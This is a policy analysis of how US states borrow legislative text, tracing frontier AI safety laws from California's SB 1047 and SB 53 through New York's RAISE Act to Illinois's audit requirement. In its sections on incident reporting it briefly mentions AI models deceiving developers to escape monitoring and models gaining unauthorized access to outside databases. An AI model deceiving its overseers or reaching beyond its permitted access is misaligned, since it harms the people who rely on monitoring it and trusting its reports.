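Well-staffed legislatures also seem to be better at choosing which policies to borrow. Shipan and Volden studied state restrictions on young people's access to tobacco in *When the smoke clears* (2014) and found that states were more likely to follow others that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking. This tendency was stronger in states with more professional legislatures and in states where local governments had already tried such restrictions.

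This is consistent with the finding that professional legislatures copy less, because Shipan and Volden measured which policies states adopted, not how much wording they copied. A state can adopt a successful policy and write most of the law itself. Shipan and Volden describe a state's own expertise and learning from other states as complements. To learn from another state's tobacco law, someone has to find out whether fewer teenagers smoke there and judge whether the law was the reason.

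Expertise also seems to help legislatures learn from other states' failures. In *Failures* (2016), Volden examined pairs of states that had the same welfare-to-work policy between 1997 and 2002. He counted a policy as failing if it did not get welfare recipients into jobs, reduce the number of people on welfare or reduce poverty. When a policy failed in one state, the other state became much more likely to abandon it. But in the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden says that this happens only where legislatures are highly professional, and that legislatures like Virginia's don't benefit.

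For AI bills, whether small legislatures learn that a copied rule has failed may matter more than how much they copy. Suppose a state adopts a chatbot rule, and two years later its health department finds that the rule made no difference. A small legislature that copied the rule might keep it for years because nobody there reads the report.

Legislators can also rely on judges to test a law for them. Hinkle (LSE, 2016) reports a study that used plagiarism software to measure how much text states borrowed from each other's laws. A new law typically took about 3 percent of its text from an earlier one. The share rose to 7 percent if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and to 21.1 percent if the state's own federal appeals court had done so. An appeals court's ruling binds every state in its circuit, so a legislature there has good reason to stay close to wording the court has accepted.

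In these cases copying is a sensible way to avoid legal mistakes, and a legislature doesn't need a large staff to read a ruling. But courts have had little time to rule on the newest AI laws, so a legislator who borrows from those laws will often have no ruling to rely on.

In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden (2021) argue that to learn from each other, states need experiments with observable results, enough time to learn from them, and policymakers with suitable expertise and incentives. Without these, competition, imitation or coercion may take the place of learning, and bad policies can spread. Shipan and Volden see a particular risk with complex policies and with policies that don't fit a state's current practices.

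Frontier AI laws lack at least two of these conditions, because they are new and the catastrophes they are meant to prevent are rare. A large staff helps with drafting, but it can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. The finding that small legislatures rewrite complex policies is also less reassuring for these laws, since they may be rewriting them without knowing which provisions matter.

### Whether copied laws work less well

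Robert Dorrell Jr. and Joshua Jansa tried to measure the downsides of copying in a 2022 *Policy & Politics* article. According to Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, they studied laws against childhood bullying, bans on youth vaping, and a model law that encourages people to register as organ donors. All or nearly all states had adopted each, so the comparison is mainly between copied laws and more original ones.

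Dorrell and Jansa measured how much of each state's laws on bullying, vaping and organ donation came from other states, then compared this with the laws' results. They used surveys from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for bullying and vaping, and registration figures from Donate Life America for organ donation. Jansa told Route Fifty that they found "about a 12% reduction in success" for copied laws. He also said that adopting a copied policy is better than adopting none.

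The study doesn't explain the difference, but Jansa suggests that copying cuts short the negotiations in which legislators hear from the people affected and foresee problems. The resulting law may fit the state's needs less well, and the officials who carry it out may care less about it. This is plausible for AI laws, since an attorney general's office that helped write a chatbot law would probably be quicker to enforce it than one that first heard of it after the governor signed it.

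Copied laws could have worse results even if their wording made no difference. If legislatures with few staff copy more, copied laws will be more common in states that also have less money for school counselors or health inspectors. A study would need to compare states with similar budgets and agencies to separate the effect of a law's text from the effect of the government that carries it out.

The template itself may also be weak. The tobacco company Reynolds American wrote a model bill on selling e-cigarettes to minors. A state that copied it may have been less successful at reducing vaping because of what Reynolds put in or left out, and might have done better by copying a stricter law. If so, the lesson for AI bills would be to look closely at who wrote a template, rather than to avoid templates.

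The 12 percent figure is also hard to apply to AI. It combines three outcomes that states can count, and it leaves out the benefits of uniform rules for companies and users. A similar study of chatbot laws may one day be possible, for example with data on calls to crisis lines. Frontier laws aim to prevent events that may never happen, so it is hard to see how anyone could measure a 12 percent difference in how well they work.

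### Errors in borrowed text

The clearest case of a copied error comes from Missouri. In 2014 Governor Jay Nixon vetoed a bill requiring criminal background checks for the "navigators" who help people enroll in insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Hansen and colleagues report that the bill cited the wrong federal statute and that legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model bill.

A careful reader could have caught this mistake by looking up the citation. A wrong citation can make a law apply to the wrong people or to nobody. The governor stopped it in Missouri, but any other state that copied the same page would have needed someone to do the same.

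Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015 had a problem that was harder to spot. It combined a provision that treats corporations as people, similar to one South Carolina had passed, with one from Texas that allows religious freedom as a defense in cases that don't involve the government. According to Hansen and colleagues, the two provisions together gave businesses enough leeway to discriminate legally against LGBT people. After a public controversy, Indiana's legislators quickly passed an amendment to clarify the law.

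Indiana's case is less clearly an error than Missouri's, since some supporters of the law may have wanted that result. But it shows that a drafter can take text that has a limited effect in each of two states and produce a law with a much broader effect.

The same could happen with AI bills. Suppose one state's bill defines "developer" as a company that trains a model. Another state's bill also includes companies that build chatbots on somebody else's model, and it requires every developer to warn chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. A third state that copied the first bill's definition and the second bill's requirement would exempt most chatbot companies, even though neither source contained a mistake.

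Hansen and colleagues also warn that text written for another state can conflict with existing laws and government structures in the state that copies it. A drafting office may correct an agency's name without checking whether that agency has the legal powers the original bill relied on.

The Missouri and Indiana cases aren't good evidence that small legislatures make more of these mistakes, because NCSL puts both states in its middle group, not among the smallest legislatures. Two examples also can't show that copied bills contain more errors than original ones. Legislators also make mistakes when they draft their own bills, and a text that several states have already used has at least had more readers.

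These cases also don't show how often AI bills inherit errors. Bills in six states included the "controlling factor" clause from Workday's template, but Workday defended the clause as a deliberate policy choice. Drafting an original bill doesn't guarantee that its text will last. Colorado, for example, passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in 2024 and later rewrote it.

### Circular definitions

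A flaw in a bill's definitions is easier to overlook than a wrong citation, because each definition can seem sensible when read alone. One such flaw is a circular definition, which leads back to itself, often through other definitions. Pham and colleagues give the example of the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit reports and background checks. Under this law, a "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", and a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it collects information to supply consumer reports.

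Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have used this to argue that some of the law's requirements don't apply to them, saying they aren't consumer reporting agencies selling consumer reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recognized the circularity when it considered whether the law covers them.

A chatbot bill could have the same problem if it defined a "companion chatbot" as a product of a "companion service", and a companion service as a company that offers companion chatbots. A company could call its product a general assistant and claim that neither definition covers it. If other states copied both definitions, the company could make the same argument there.

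Pham and colleagues find such loops by turning the definitions into a network. Each defined term is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every other defined term its definition uses. If following the arrows from a term leads back to it, the definitions are circular.

The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, defines three terms in a loop. It defines "process" as doing something with "personal data". The definition of personal data excludes "de-identified data", and the definition of de-identified data uses the word "process".

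This loop is less serious than the one in the credit reporting law. The bill could define "process" as performing operations on any data, and specify personal data wherever a duty applies only to personal data. Pham and colleagues stress that some loops need only a small clarification, while others may create a loophole. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of a bill's quality.

A state that copies a whole template also copies the loops in its definitions, but copying only some of the definitions can cause different problems. The American Privacy Rights Act, another 2024 bill in Congress, defines 60 terms. Its definition of "sensitive covered data" refers to 18 of the others, so a state borrowing it would also need those 18 definitions or equivalents. The term "individual" appears in 36 other definitions. A state that narrowed it to its own residents would change all 36, and a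 drafter short of time might not check them.

Some definitions are vague without being circular. Pham and colleagues mention research showing that AI-related laws don't always clearly define a "clear and conspicuous" notice. Legislators may leave a term vague on purpose so that an agency can fill in the details. If another state copies the term without giving any agency that job, companies may not learn what it requires until somebody sues.

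Software could do some of this checking for a legislature with few lawyers. Pham and colleagues propose that legislatures adopt a common file format, because bills now come as PDFs, Word documents and web pages that programs have trouble reading consistently. Before a bill reaches a committee, a program could then list the loops in its definitions and the terms that many others depend on. A lawyer would still have to read each loop to see whether a company could use it to escape the law.

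## Tracing the frontier safety laws from California to New York

California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York enacted one in December. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June, however, before California's legislature passed its own. Much of the New York bill's wording came from an older California bill that the governor had vetoed. A study that records only adoptions would miss that borrowing, because the source never became law.

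Reading the versions in order also shows when a provision changed, which narrows down who could have changed it. For example, New York's whistleblower protection disappeared from the bill before the legislature voted, so the later deal with Governor Hochul was not the cause. But a bill's text doesn't record who asked for a change, and the people who describe the changes in letters, interviews and press releases are usually defending a position.

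### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both chambers in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensively modified versions of them. Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol." The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

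A developer could follow its protocol and still break the law. It had to "take reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, the bill's term for catastrophes, and it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling one. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. SB 1047 required courts to consider the quality of the protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, so a company that followed a poor protocol could still lose.

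A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum rose to 30 percent for a later violation. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum fines were therefore $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

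Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

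Technology companies had other objections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't shut down. But the final version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only their own training and the copies they controlled. Open-source developers had more reason to worry about the bill's restriction on releasing models, which also covered the risk from copies that other people had modified.

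Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had "mixed feelings" about the bill. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that it would have made companies comply with precise tests that might quickly become outdated. This criticism was also somewhat overstated, because the final text let developers choose their tests, though they could not choose the standard by which a court would judge them.

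### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener notes that the group's final report, released on 17 June 2025, endorsed no specific bill.

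*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage the risks of their models but would have to disclose enough for others to check. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, says the ideas include publishing companies' internal safety findings and creating a public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines. The report also favored whistleblower protections and testing by independent experts.

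SB 1047 was meant to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, whereas the report's main aim was to get evidence about how dangerous the models were. The report let Wiener return with a bill that followed the advice of the governor's own experts, which would make it hard for the governor to reject. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced the same path from SB 1047 through the veto and the working group to the new bill.

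### New York borrows from the vetoed bill

While the experts were still working, New York's legislature took up the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. The version that passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has clear traces of SB 1047. Both bills' definitions of a safety incident include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights.

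New York's bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and rules for companies that rent out computing power. It still prohibited large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Most duties began at deployment instead of training.

The penalties in New York's RAISE Act look like a simplified version of those in California's SB 1047. SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. RAISE set fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which equal SB 1047's caps for a $100 million training run. For a $1 billion training run, RAISE's maximum first penalty was a tenth of SB 1047's.

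An earlier version of the New York bill, S. 6953-A, was closer to SB 1047. It protected whistleblowers, required a yearly outside audit, and let courts hold affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying. All three provisions were gone by June.

The sponsors also narrowed the definition of critical harm. If a terrorist used a model to help design a weapon, the earlier version could count the harm against the developer if its activities had made the attack "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June version, the attorney general would have had to prove that those activities were a substantial factor in the attack, that the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and that better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

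Both houses passed RAISE on 12 June 2025, five days before California's working group released its final report.

### SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. A floor analysis by the California Legislature lists its official sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, which was the stronger bill. The Assembly put SB 53 into its final form on 5 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

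The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't require these approaches to be effective, but it does penalize a company that fails to follow its own framework, so a careful lawyer could advise the company to promise little in it.

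SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, bar on release, outside audit, and right for the attorney general to see the unredacted framework on request. But it also adds some provisions. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

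Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked the risks of smaller models, applies even more to SB 53. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold still have to publish basic information and report incidents. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. Newsom's stated reason for the veto therefore doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. The two bills differ most in what they require of companies and the penalties companies can face.

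Anthropic published its own proposal on 7 July 2025, after New York's legislature had voted and before California settled on its final text. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls for a public "Secure Development Framework" and notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar documents. Anthropic opposed more detailed rules. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quotes the company's warning that "rigid government-imposed standards" would do harm because methods for testing models become outdated within months.

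Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and praised its disclosure requirements as better than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The law clearly resembles Anthropic's proposal, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was the source. SB 1047 had already included a requirement to publish a protocol in 2024, and the working group had recommended disclosure three weeks before Anthropic did.

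In one respect, Anthropic's proposal would have covered more companies than SB 53 does. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) gives the suggested cutoffs as about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. The proposal would have covered a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $2 billion research budget, but SB 53's main duties don't apply to it.

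Some of SB 53's text may have come from New York. The June version of RAISE required an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualified as an incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The same list appears in the same order in SB 53 but not in SB 1047's reporting rule. The same advocates may instead have given the list to both states.

### New York replaces its own text

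Governor Hochul did not receive RAISE until December. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with California's or to veto it. City & State describes a stalemate in which she treated the California text as her best offer and legislators refused to weaken the bill that much.

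In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote, Hochul criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since SB 53 lists what a framework must discuss, while RAISE relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". But wanting clearer rules doesn't explain cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

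Industry pressure is a more likely explanation. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a dispute between technology companies and the sponsors. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the industry in New York, thanked the governor and welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce conflicting rules. Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws, though he also called the compromise the strongest law in the country.

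The bill that carried out the deal, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies SB 53's definitions almost word for word, along with California's finding that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks. The sponsors won some changes. A framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, not just how it approaches them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and that period also starts when they have good reason to believe one has occurred.

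New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it covers fewer events than the June version of RAISE would have, because the final act adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. Suppose hackers steal the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Under SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours, because it increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the theft counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

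New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers fund the office and must file a statement with it every two years identifying their major owners. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's incident reports, the New York office has broad authority to write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. Developers also need the office's agreement to submit summaries of internal risks on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California they can choose another reasonable schedule themselves. These differences could matter more in the long run than the wording change from "approaches" to "handles".

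The replacement bill, A. 9449, appeared 18 days after Hochul signed RAISE and contains drafting errors. SB 53 exempts summaries of internal risks from public records requests and cites the section that requires them. A. 9449 has a similar exemption but cites section 1421, although the requirement is in section 1422. The part New York wrote itself sets a fine for operating a "large frontier model", a term the bill never defines. A court could probably work out both meanings. New York has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, so a large staff evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes.

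The text also differs from the deal as Hochul described it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that developers could explain the limits of their knowledge when reporting on a model that an outsider had modified, but A. 9449 has no such sentence.

The signed bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so on paper New York barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models for eight days. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

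### What survived

The last column compares the two final laws with SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE, passed June 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE, as amended 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same, plus some smaller models trained on a larger one's output | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Kept |
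| Financial threshold | More than $100 million in computing | More than $100 million in computing | More than $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | Weakened |
| Catastrophic risk | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from certain causes | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Damage threshold weakened; models evading control added |
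| Safety framework | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Must "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe how the company "approaches" risk | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risk | Kept but weakened |
| Full shutdown | Required | No | No | No | Dropped |
| Bar on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Deadline kept in New York, weakened in California; fewer incidents count in both |
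| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | No | Employees who work on safety risks | No | Weakened in California, dropped in New York |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | No | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Dropped in California, added in New York |

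Some of these labels leave out changes in the other direction. SB 1047's percentage penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's penalties apply to any failure to publish a required document. A company whose sole violation was failing to publish a document would therefore risk a fine under SB 53 but perhaps only a court order under SB 1047. Still, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

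The number of companies the thresholds cover is also uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above 10^26 operations. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom publish their models' training compute. Anthropic, for instance, isn't on that list but has published a framework for complying with SB 53.

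### Workable rules or existing practice?

One explanation for the convergence is that legislators kept what was workable. Nobody had an agreed method for deciding whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk", so a ban on releasing such models would have left companies and courts without a clear standard. A company can publish a framework without solving that problem, and the disclosures may help legislators write better rules later. Shared definitions also make compliance simpler. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's alignment with California a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules become the standard elsewhere.

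The less flattering explanation is that legislators kept the requirements that companies already met. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 formalizes practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company sees this as a benefit because developers can no longer quietly drop their commitments when competition increases.

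These explanations overlap, since several companies already publish frameworks, which is good evidence that publishing one is workable. But workability can't be the whole explanation, because California and New York each left out provisions that were workable but not standard practice. California chose a 15-day deadline over the 72 hours that some data breach rules use. New York dropped whistleblower protection, which CSIS calls highly effective and cheap. Both states removed outside audits from their bills, though Illinois later required them.

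Existing practice can't fully explain the laws' requirements either. Making a voluntary promise enforceable creates a new obligation for companies, and California's summaries of internal risks and New York's ownership filings go further still. Not every company had good practices to formalize. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The shutdown requirement fits neither explanation well, because a company can presumably already switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

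The successive versions of the bills suggest that the governors kept the stricter provisions out of the final laws. Both legislatures passed a ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Hochul signed New York's only on condition that the legislature remove the ban. Companies could therefore block the ban by persuading the governor, without persuading most legislators. CSIS instead describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in writing many of the rules. That explains the shared framework requirement well, but not why the governors rejected the stricter provisions.

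Anthropic's position has since moved closer to SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that AI was advancing so fast that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. This would give the government more direct control than SB 1047, which would have left release decisions to developers and let the attorney general sue. The proposal was for a federal law, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic would have supported the same powers in California or New York.

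### Carrying out SB 53

The most detailed study of how to implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma, meant to produce evidence that legislators lack. If they act before they understand AI's risks, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm.

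The study finds that much of the law's effect depends on questions California has yet to settle, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It predicts that the early decisions will shape the state's approach for years. California also needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

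Fuller incident information is needed partly because of how SB 53 is worded. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If such a break-in injures nobody, SB 53 generally doesn't require the developer to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services has no general power to expand the law's definition of a reportable incident. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

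The study's description of SB 53 as empowering government to verify companies' claims is generous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by a group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports this objection. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted parts of their documents for five years but, unlike SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE, doesn't require them to hand these over on request.

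Several contributors to the Carnegie study know the subject well but aren't neutral judges of whether "trust but verify" was the right choice. Cuéllar co-led the working group whose approach the law follows, and he has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

The evidence that SB 53 is meant to produce will take time to reach other legislatures. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and New York's until 2028.

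## Tracing the outside audit requirement to Illinois

Legislators in California and New York wrote outside audits into their frontier AI bills and then took them out, but Illinois kept them in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. SB 315 copies so much from the other two laws that the audit is its main new duty. The audit addresses a weakness in California's law, which gives the state no regular way to check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

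### Earlier versions of the audit

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's S. 6953-A also included a yearly audit, but that requirement was removed before the legislature voted in June 2025.

The bill that New York passed in June did not require an audit, and neither does the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The June version only required developers to review their own protocols every year, as the *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes. Governor Hochul's deal therefore can't have removed an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) mistakenly says that New York passed an audit requirement and lost it in the negotiations that followed. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*,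 also mistakenly reports that New York requires a single audit.

California's audit requirement returned for less than two months in 2025. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly audits to SB 53, citing the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The committee approved the amended bill 9–0. The Assembly amended it again on 2 and 5 September, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and a later analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of the audit requirement among the recent changes.

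SB 53 still requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to state in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. Massachusetts' S. 2630 has only this weaker requirement because it copies California's text.

Michigan's HB 4668, which Republican Sarah Lightner introduced on 24 June 2025, includes a full audit requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) compared the bill with New York's RAISE bill. The Michigan bill's audit section is nearly the same as one in an Illinois bill from earlier that year, HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. Both bills require developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every year and publish the report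 within 90 days. The auditor must also list any part of the company's protocol that is too unclear to check. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) adds that the auditor must have staff or contractors with "technical expertise in the safety of foundation models". SB 315 has the same phrase with "frontier" in place of "foundation".

| Bill | Outside audit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
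| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly from 2026 | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| New York S. 6953-A (2025) | Yearly | Gone before the June 2025 vote |
| Illinois HB 3506 (2025) | Yearly | SB 315 passed instead |
| Michigan HB 4668 (2025) | Yearly from 2026 | Still in a House committee in March 2026 |
| California SB 53 (July 2025 version) | Yearly from 2030 | Assembly removed the audit in September 2025 |
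| Massachusetts S. 2630 | None, only disclosure of outside assessments | Not law as of July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly from 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026 |

### Rival bills in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI's bill, SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for catastrophes, including those involving biological or nuclear weapons, if the company had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on AI liability bills, called this approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

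Anthropic supported SB 3261, an Illinois bill that covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. Its House companion appears to be HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech. HB 4705 provided for outside audits. It also barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a ban much like those Newsom and Hochul had rejected.

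None of these became the law. The legislature instead used SB 315, which Senator Don Harmon had filed in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois leaders file such placeholders so members have a bill to fill later. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 and three more on 19, 20 and 21 May. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. A study that relied on introduction dates would place SB 315 months before New York's vote on RAISE, although the bill's AI text came almost a year after that vote.

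The bill already included the audit requirement on 13 May, when Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, replaced the bill's whole text and set qualifications for auditors. Didech, whose own bill was broader, became the House sponsor. SB 315 did not include the child safety duties or the ban on deploying dangerous models.

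### What the audit involves

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. It defines these developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California does.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

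The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which overstates what the law requires. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having two teams test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release. The auditor would check whether both teams ran the tests, but the law doesn't require the auditor to assess the quality of those tests.

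The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

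SB 315's audit section gives the state no right to see the unredacted report. The company must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but it only has to give officials a version "with redactions" on request. Michigan's bill and HB 3506 would have let the attorney general inspect the full version. SB 315 exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have some. The attorney general might obtain one in an investigation, but the bill doesn't make such access routine.

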